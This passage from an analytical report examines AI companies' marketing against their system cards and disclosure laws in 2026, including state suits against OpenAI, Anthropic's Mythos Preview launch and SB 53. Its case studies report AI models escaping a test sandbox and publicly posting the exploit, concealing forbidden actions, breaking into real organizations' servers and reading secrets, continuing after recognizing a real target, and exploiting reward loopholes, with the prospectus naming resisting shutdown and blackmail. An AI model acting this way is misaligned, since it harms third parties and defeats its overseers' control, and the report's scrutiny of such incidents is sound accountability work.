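OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. Its spokesman added that "no system can be perfect" and that the company would keep working with experts on safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). If OpenAI used "industry-leading" in an ad, a regulator could treat it as a comparison that needs evidence rather than as puffery, as NAD did with Samsung's "smartest."

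The attorneys general also allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children under 13, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. Under the FTC's approach, an age limit in the terms of use would not necessarily correct marketing that gave parents a different impression. But the states are suing under their own laws, and they will have to show what OpenAI's marketing conveyed.

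A ruling may depend heavily on a claim's exact wording. OpenAI could easily prove that ChatGPT has parental controls. A claim that it is safe for teenagers is much broader, and OpenAI could be asked how it tested this. If OpenAI said only that it took safety seriously, it could argue that nobody would read this as a factual promise.

Two other states have filed similar suits. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. McLaughlin summarizes the suit as alleging that ChatGPT "concealed serious risks, suppressed internal safety warnings, and deceived Floridians." Before suing, Florida's attorney general had begun a criminal inquiry into whether ChatGPT played a part in a shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI denies any such link.

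Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman, partly over ChatGPT's accuracy, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Texas alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and safe while releasing an undertrained product without adequate guardrails, and that ChatGPT's errors publicly humiliated professionals. OpenAI responded that it had worked closely with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, and that it wanted to help states develop rules for the whole industry, "not just one company."

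These are all allegations, and the cases appear to be at an early stage. On December 4, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) still described the central charge in the eight suits as an allegation by the states.

Besides changes to advertising, financial penalties and damages, the eight states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A finding that OpenAI's ads were misleading would not by itself strongly justify that restriction.

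Better advertising might not protect users much either. If ChatGPT's users respond to warnings as the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did, much of the alleged harm could remain even after OpenAI corrected a misleading impression.

### The FTC's demands and its proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It has sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The demands came after incidents in which the companies' models hacked into websites. They are not accusations, and the FTC has said little about the investigation.

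Incident records could be evidence in a deception case. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked while its own records showed repeated failures, the FTC could argue that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim. If the company had made no such claim, the records would be weaker evidence of deception.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a separate policy statement on accuracy, which concerns how companies design their models. The FTC's earlier AI cases were mostly about exaggerated capabilities. Workado, for example, advertised that it could identify AI-written text with over 98% accuracy, but testing showed 53%. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that a company may be deceiving users if it deliberately steers a model toward undisclosed aims that conflict with the accuracy and objectivity they expect. The FTC's examples include changing answers to advance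 an ideology, to respond to political pressure or to avoid liability under some state laws.

The FTC derives these expectations partly from advertising. In a passage quoted by the law firm Reed Smith (2026), it writes that AI companies "aggressively market themselves" as building products that distill all human knowledge. A company could avoid liability by clearly and repeatedly telling users what other aims its model has, but as in the Apple case, fine print or terms of service would not be enough.

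Under the proposal, hallucinations (false answers that result from the technology's limits) are generally less of a concern than deliberate steering. Texas, however, includes ChatGPT's inaccurate answers among its complaints. The two positions are compatible, because an unintentional error is not deceptive in itself, but a company that advertises its model as reliable still needs evidence for that claim.

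The proposal might also affect hazard safeguards, though this is not its focus. Someone whose biology question is openly refused knows that a safeguard blocked the answer. If a developer trained its model to give a deliberately worse answer without telling the user, the FTC's reasoning would seem to apply. Anthropic tells customers on its product page that an older model answers some blocked requests, which is the kind of disclosure the proposal would favor.

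Public comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. The most contested part may be its view that state laws requiring such steering conflict with federal law and are therefore invalid. For advertising, the weaker point is its assumption about what users expect. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what a chatbot's "confidence" meant, so the FTC should survey users before deciding what they all believe about accuracy.

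### Whether lawsuits punish candor

Companies reasonably worry that if they describe hazards in detail, lawyers can use the description to prove that they knew about them. The FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that customers needed the information. Loeb & Loeb warns that anything a company admits or changes during an NAD inquiry may later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The buyers in the Apple case quoted NAD's findings in their amended complaint. A cautious legal department might conclude that the company should test less and write less down.

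Advertising rules may also cover technical documents. NAD treated Microsoft's support pages as advertising because they were part of a website where Microsoft sold Copilot. By that reasoning, a system card linked from a product page might count too.

But the companies in these cases mostly got into trouble for what their marketing claimed or left out. The first complaint in the Apple case came a month before NAD announced its findings, so the buyers did not need those findings to sue. Apple's problem was the headline, which a more candid support page would not have made any worse.

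Some cases directly concern concealment. The FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, of failing to disclose that it had helped design a supposedly independent test and had removed negative findings from the report. In a 2024 settlement, Evolv had to let some customers cancel their contracts. Florida similarly alleges that the public did not see internal warnings at OpenAI. If Florida proves this, other companies would have reason to publish such warnings sooner.

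Companies can be penalized for advertising AI capabilities they have not tested. DoNotPay claimed that its "robot lawyer" could perform like a human lawyer, but the company had not had lawyers check the quality of the product's work. The FTC objected partly to this lack of evidence, and DoNotPay had to pay $193,000.

Lawsuits can therefore make a company either less or more likely to warn about hazards. In the earlier example, a company with a hazardous model warned because $4 million in attention and $15 million in avoided penalties outweighed the $10 million cost. If the risk of being quoted in lawsuits adds $10 million to the cost of warning, the company stays silent, because the $20 million cost exceeds the $19 million benefit. If the same lawsuits also raise the expected penalty for concealment by $5 million, the benefit rises to $24 million and the company warns again.

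Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger for AI companies. The reply to the candor argument seems strongest when a company makes a specific claim in its marketing, because it can then reduce its legal risk by making the ad match the system card. The reply is weaker when the company makes no claim, because the FTC has little to call misleading if a developer publishes nothing about biological hazards in its ads or elsewhere. Deception law also mainly protects customers, and the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model or seen an ad for it.

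## Case studies of frontier model launches

Most disputes over AI advertising concern a gap between what a company promoted and what it knew or delivered. These gaps are easiest to see in a single launch, when a company describes the same model in two documents on the same day. Much of the detailed evidence from 2026 concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, two of only four developers in the 2025 Stanford index that published risk tests with their flagship models. Their releases also drew scrutiny because of unusual events. These launches can show how a company divides information between marketing and technical documents, but not how often other developers do the same.

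### Mythos Preview in the announcement and the system card

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduces the model as part of a program to secure important software. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

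Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In this account, Anthropic presented the danger as coming from other people, warning that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread to attackers.

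Anthropic describes a second danger, the model's own conduct, in the system card it released the same day. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they seemed to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

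Anthropic adds that all the severe incidents came from versions that predated some of its most effective training. It calls the final model the best-aligned it has released, yet thinks the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any so far. It compares the model to a skilled mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice guide would by taking them on harder climbs. Likewise, people give a more capable model harder tasks and watch it less closely.

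The text of the announcement has none of this, only a pointer to the system card for more on the model's "safety properties."

| Subject | Announcement | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Thousands of severe flaws, with three examples | Finds unknown flaws with little human help |
| Building attacks | Many working exploits, almost all without human steering | Test scores, and a note that most successes in one test used the same two bugs |
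| Well-defended targets | Example of an old flaw in OpenBSD | An early version found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox |
| Misconduct by the model | Nothing | Unrequested publication of an exploit, and rare attempts at concealment |
| Reason for limiting access | Danger from attackers | The same, with a footnote that the company's safety policy did not require it |

Anthropic's safety framework did not stop the release, but the footnote matters because a reader of the announcement could easily assume that it had. Under that framework, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low." It lists four risks there, which do not include cyberattacks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research.

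Anthropic can call the danger severe in one document and low in the other without contradicting itself, partly because it uses two definitions of "catastrophic". In its safety policy, the word refers to harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a much lower bar, which includes more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost $1 billion would meet the second definition but probably not the first. Both definitions appear in a footnote of the system card, where few readers of the announcement will find them.

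The card also reports a favorable result that Anthropic did not advertise. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic did not take this as proof that research was moving four times as fast, and estimated the overall effect at less than a factor of two. It also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought. The fourfold figure would probably have been useful in marketing, but its qualifications take a page to explain.

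### How the hacking claims held up

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated. The group's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. An attacker needs both abilities, and the announcement treats them together.

Anthropic's claim about exploits holds up well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is compatible with this result. It reports a significant improvement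 on multi-step simulated attacks and a continued but less striking improvement on shorter security puzzles.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for an enormous search, so the increase is weak evidence of the model's skill. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

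Some evidence suggests that they would have. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, which is heavily audited, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the tools the project already had. But curl is a single project, and other AI tools had already scanned its code, so there may have been little left to find.

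Anthropic did not report, in either the announcement or the card's cybersecurity chapter, what an older model would have found for the same money. It led the announcement with the number of flaws, the figure most affected by spending. The card included stronger evidence of a leap, from exploit tests such as one on Firefox. But Anthropic had turned off some of the browser's defenses for that test, so the scores are not success rates against the version people use.

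Early users noticed more practical changes. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes one person who said that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt, while older models needed detailed instructions. Cisco's security chief valued its speed and how it helped reduce false alarms. Reducing false alarms saves defenders a lot of work, though it makes a less striking headline than finding "thousands of vulnerabilities."

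Part of the public argument arose because two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name. Skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, but some of those tests had used an early version, and the version partners received in April was much stronger. The system card's outside testers also had an early snapshot, so the model's failures in their tests may understate what the released version could do. According to Epoch AI, the UK institute later reported that the April version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while no other model completed it.

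### Hazard warnings as advertising

Critics saw the announcement as marketing. The Straits Times opinion column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and notes that the warning came with a slick video while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The column also cites research going back to the 1940s that found people can be more persuasive when they admit weaknesses in their own case.

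In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that dates back to 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous and then released it anyway. Some of the people behind that decision, including Dario Amodei, now run Anthropic.

On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The release is weaker evidence of a publicity stunt than it may seem, because a sincere precaution would also have ended in a release. Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted customers to use such models at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

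Anthropic's announcement publicized a list of software bugs, while the story of the model breaking out of its test environment and posting the details online appeared only in the system card. That story would have frightened people at least as much. The publicized hazard is also a capability that security teams would pay for, whereas a model that conceals rule-breaking is hard to sell. One would expect this selection in promotion, but also in an announcement about a cybersecurity program, so it doesn't prove a motive.

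Another way to judge the warning is by what it cost Anthropic. The company gave up general sales for a time and paid for a great deal of free use, though it planned to charge participants afterward, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Nobody outside the company knows whether the attention was worth more than the lost sales.

Independent testers confirmed a large part of the warning, so it seems wrong to call it nothing but advertising. The milder criticism that a true warning also worked as advertising is much harder to reject, and the facts Anthropic chose for the announcement give it some support.

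Anthropic does not appear to have answered the charge about Mythos directly. The closest thing to a reply came in August, when Amodei responded to Gavin Baker, an investor who had complained that Amodei's warnings were feeding a public backlash against AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Amodei said his messaging had covered risks and benefits about equally. He blamed a general "crisis of trust" and thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. In the same exchange, which Fortune (2026) also covered, he argued that an advertising campaign would not repair that trust.

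This reply addresses Baker's complaint that warnings hurt the industry, whereas the critics of Mythos think warnings help Anthropic. US Senator Bernie Moreno took Baker's side shortly before the share offering, calling Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

Both complaints could be right. A company that warns about AI gets a reputation for care, while the resulting public distrust and regulation affect every developer. Each company therefore has more reason to warn than the industry as a whole does. Fortune (2026) makes the related criticism that Anthropic, by linking its brand with safety, implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe, whereas airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising and put it in the briefing before takeoff. But airlines can leave safety out of their ads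 because every passenger gets the briefing anyway, while most people who use a chatbot will never open a system card.

### Later launches and late documents

In the major releases of autumn 2026, OpenAI likewise gave the reasons to doubt GPT-6 Astra's perfect exploit score only in the system card, and Anthropic put its qualification of Mythos 5.2's bug-finding record in a footnote. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, neither the marketing nor the technical documents specified what result would have put the 5.2 models over the higher biological threshold.

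Footnotes on product pages can also leave buyers unsure whether scores are comparable. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, warns that each company's scores on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, come from different tasks, which suggests that the scores cannot be compared. But when Epoch AI used earlier scores from the same test, it checked with Irregular, the company that made it, and learned that they were comparable across developers. The tasks may differ but be equally hard, or the test may have changed since June, and the page could have cleared this up with one more sentence.

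An omission that directly affects customers can cause a company trouble much faster than one about hazards. When Anthropic released its Mythos-class model in June, it quietly downgraded certain requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that within two days the company was changing course in response to criticism. Anthropic may well have had a good reason for the downgrade, but customers who pay for the best model want to know when they are getting less. That information belongs in promotional material, even if the company has also disclosed it elsewhere.

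In 2025, some companies released frontier models before publishing their model cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Until the cards appeared, customers had the companies' promotional claims but no official account of the hazard tests.

By contrast, Anthropic published Mythos Preview's card on the day it announced the model. It had never before published a card for a model it was not putting on general sale. One small drawback of publishing so quickly was that Anthropic had to correct the card the next day, partly because it had attributed a quotation to the wrong model and partly to match an outside group's latest findings. The card lists such corrections by date, which seems much better than waiting three weeks for a perfect document.

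### When test agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to explain that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. No launch post or system card had covered these incidents. A system card describes what a developer knows at release, so it can't include an incident that nobody has noticed yet.

Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models broke into, disclosed the incident first. OpenAI (2026) followed about a week later, on July 21. Its post names one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, describes the other as a more capable prerelease model, and calls the incident unprecedented. But the headline presents the two companies as partners addressing a security incident and does not say that OpenAI's models caused it. The post also promotes OpenAI's cyber models by encouraging security teams to apply for access.

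OpenAI described these findings as preliminary, added dated updates on July 28 and 29, and promised a full report. It published the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on August 26, five weeks after the first post. The report runs to more than 30 pages and covers the incident, the changes OpenAI was making and a timeline of key events.

The extra detail was mostly unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists much of what the report added:

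- A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and staff decided that the test could continue.
- About a month before that, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission.
- The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.
- They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, in OpenAI's own systems.
- In some training runs, OpenAI had rewarded models that got results by unintended methods, which may have reinforced the habit.

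OpenAI wrote in its July post that its security team discovered the activity internally. According to the August report, staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, which makes the discovery less impressive. Some delay was reasonable because investigators need time to reconstruct what happened, but people who read only the July post got a noticeably more favorable picture of the company.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), was more detailed. It came out on July 30 and gives the date of each step. Anthropic began checking its own tests on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all cyber tests that day. It had identified three incidents by July 24 and contacted the affected organizations on July 27. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model got into real systems. The account also describes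 how each of the three models involved behaved, including one that realized its target was real and continued anyway.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First public account | July 21, after Hugging Face's own | July 30 |
| How it came to light | Both OpenAI and Hugging Face detected the activity | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Missed earlier | Warning signs in May and June | Incidents from January and April onward |
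| Later account | Technical report on August 26 | Further report with a fourth incident |
| Outside reviewers | METR and Redwood Research | METR |

The end of Anthropic's post reads more like marketing. After commending OpenAI for its openness, Anthropic lists four ways its own incidents compare favorably. One is that it found them through a proactive review, before the affected organizations had noticed anything. That is to its credit, but as Rep. Casar's office pointed out, the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Another is that its newest model stopped once it recognized a real target, although Anthropic had sensibly warned earlier in the post that three isolated incidents were too few to support conclusions about newer models.

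The count of three incidents later rose to four. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first review had missed a batch of test records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They included a January break-in in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read one person's private information and stopped only when it ran out of computing budget. A figure like 141,006 makes a search look exhaustive, and readers had no way to tell that some records were missing until an outside review led to their discovery.

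Anthropic also changed its emphasis. In July, it wrote that the conduct of one model, Mythos 5, fell short of ideal. In the later report, according to SecurityWeek, the company said this incident concerned it most.

Disclosure by one company seems to have helped others find their own problems. OpenAI's post led to Anthropic's review, and on July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests. Two days later, according to a separate OpenAI post, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked a real system. The four companies that disclosed incidents, counting Hugging Face, therefore look worse in the public record than developers that never checked. A developer that has reported no such incidents may have had none, or may not have read through its test records.

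Customers would have to know these reports exist to find them. Linking to them from each affected model's product page and system card would take very little effort.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

A company that offers shares to the public in the US must tell investors what could go wrong. The prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 has 93 pages of risks out of 335, more than a quarter of the document, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The rocket and AI company SpaceX used 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's risk section has about four and a half times as many words as Meta's, based on figures from Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

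The length of Anthropic's list of risk factors is a poor measure of danger. A finance professor told CBS News that companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of. Many of Anthropic's are ordinary, such as losing key staff, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists Amodei's personal reputation among them. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a risk, while adding a paragraph takes almost no effort, so careful and careless companies will both include it.

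Anthropic warns of misuse in both its prospectus and its marketing. It tells investors that criminals could use its models for weapons and cyberattacks, and the FAQ on the Fable 5.2 product page has a similar warning. The documents differ more on the model's own conduct, which Anthropic had left out of the Mythos Preview announcement. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that models could "resist shutdown," resort to blackmail to stay in operation, or get into other organizations' systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* adds that Anthropic cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example.

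In the risk section, Anthropic also tells investors that its models could develop faster than it can evaluate and safeguard them. The 5.2 launch post presents the same rapid progress as an achievement, with examples of models that solve physics problems and design working devices.

The prospectus describes these hazards mainly as threats to the business. An accident, even one caused by another company's model, could damage Anthropic's reputation, provoke regulation or reduce its income. This focus makes sense in a document for shareholders, but it doesn't replace a risk report that assesses danger to the public.

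A prospectus is also a sales document. Anthropic's founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers." Boston 25 News observes that Anthropic presents the share offering as a step toward reducing those dangers. For an investor who accepts this, the risk section is a reason to buy, much as the warning about hacking gave security teams a reason to want Mythos Preview.

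The filing's most quoted line also changed in news coverage. According to Boston 25 News, the filing discusses concerns that advanced AI systems in general could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run them without enough safeguards. CBS News attributes the danger to Anthropic's own technology and omits the condition about safeguards. Readers of the CBS version could think that Anthropic expects its products to threaten humanity even with working safeguards.

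Anthropic could have limited this by opening with a short, complete statement of the risk that reporters could copy. It could also put the same statement on its product pages, because the warning about break-ins is at least as useful to a business deciding whether to let Claude operate its computers as it is to a shareholder.

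## Legal duties and proposed standards for reports and summaries

Securities law governs what Anthropic must tell investors about its risks. Since January 1, 2026, a California law has also governed what AI developers must tell the public about theirs. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice. These rules mostly concern technical documents, and a developer can satisfy many of them with a rather uninformative document. Researchers and at least one investor have therefore proposed more specific formats.

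### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

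The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model's every step therefore seems to fall outside the cyberattack part. Most of the harms in the state lawsuits over ChatGPT and young users would also fall outside the definition.

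The law's central section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

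Any frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can meet the requirement by including this information in a system card.

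The word "summaries" makes this requirement weak. A company could probably comply with a paragraph reporting that it had assessed biological risk and found the model below its threshold. The section does not require the number of questions, the score or the margin of error. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish far more than that.

The publication deadline may matter more. In 2025 Google and xAI published model cards weeks after releasing the models, and a large developer that did this with a covered model today would probably break the law. Releasing a model only to selected partners also counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic therefore appears to have been required to publish a report on Mythos Preview, even though the model was not on general sale.

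SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers statements in general, so an advertisement or an executive's interview could violate it. Unlike the deception test in advertising law, the ban does not depend on how a statement affects customers. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

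The ban covers false reassurance. Read literally, it would also apply to a company that knowingly exaggerated a catastrophic danger for publicity. No court appears to have considered this reading.

The law partly closes the gap that consumer protection leaves when a company says nothing about biological hazards, because large developers now have to publish at least a summary. But a developer can still leave the finding out of its launch post, because the ban applies only to what a company states.

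California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to count as a large frontier developer, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

An early dispute over SB 53 shows how a vague framework can make the law hard to enforce. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability, and the group believed OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. OpenAI said this reading was wrong, but called the framework's wording "ambiguous"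 and pointed to a clarification in the model's safety report. A reader of the framework alone could reasonably have expected the safeguards.

SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and other organizations probably would not have qualified. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public records law, and the state will release only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. The public will therefore still depend largely on companies' own posts to learn what happened in a particular incident.

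*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report leaves some practical questions open, including how detailed frameworks should be. One author now works for the California agency that receives the incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers works for OpenAI.

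California may soon go further. On November 18, the state proposed safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Descriptions of the act written before then may be out of date.

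The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two laws as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California's law requires a description of how a developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. That difference may make a vague framework easier to challenge in New York.

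New York developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the law and can write rules, so it could eventually specify what a good summary contains.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they have complied, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments in a machine-readable format. This will make it easier to collect results from several companies, but it won't help readers compare labels such as "High" and "CB-1".

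A New York bill, the State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), deals most directly with the gap between marketing and technical evidence. Each year, an outside verifier would check whether a developer's public statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's own findings. These statements would presumably include launch posts. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days, and the developer would have to link to it. The bill went to a committee in July and is not law.

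The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which could make the verifier reluctant to upset a client. To limit this, the bill would forbid payment that depends on the result and, from 2029, require state accreditation.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write capability thresholds into law, but a weaker reason not to require companies to report sample sizes, since every test has one.

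### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers the risks the company assessed, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

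Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and the model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. In California, developers publish the main report itself and redact parts of it.

Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. When they update one, Zhu explains, they must include a changelog of how and why it changed and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

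| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Report at release | Public, with summaries of risk assessments | The same | Full report to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| Changed framework | New text and justification within 30 days | The same | Changelog, with the update to the AI Office in five business days |
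| Sensitive details | Developer explains redactions and keeps the originals for five years | The same | Developer may remove them from the public summary |

The code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but learn little else about it. At the highest, they can inspect and retrain the model and see comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it. A system card that mentions "external testing" would be much more informative if it gave the level of access and the number of days evaluators had.

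### STREAM and standards for safety claims

None of these rules prescribes how to report an individual test. STREAM, proposed by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues in 2025, sets out how to report chemical and biological tests. A developer following it would explain which threat a test relates to, how the test works, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, how the model and any human comparison group scored, and what the developer concluded. STREAM includes a three-page template.

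The STREAM team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. AI companies therefore had some say in a standard that would apply to them, which may make it more practical but also less demanding.

A full entry of this kind would partly address Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing cutoff score for Anthropic's higher biological threshold, though it would not make a bad test useful.

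*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the conclusions that companies and researchers draw from tests. Its proposed standards for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would apply to papers that argue a model is below a threshold, has adequate safeguards or is fit for release. A test score alone would not count as a safety claim, but a statement that the score shows the model is safe enough would.

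Researchers would list each such claim along with the version of the model they tested, the conditions and the main uncertainties. How strongly they could state the claim would depend on who could check the evidence:

| Who can check the evidence | What the researchers may conclude |
|---|---|
| Anyone, because prompts, code and scoring rules are public | Whatever the results ordinarily support |
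| A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Nobody outside the company | Background only, which cannot justify a release |

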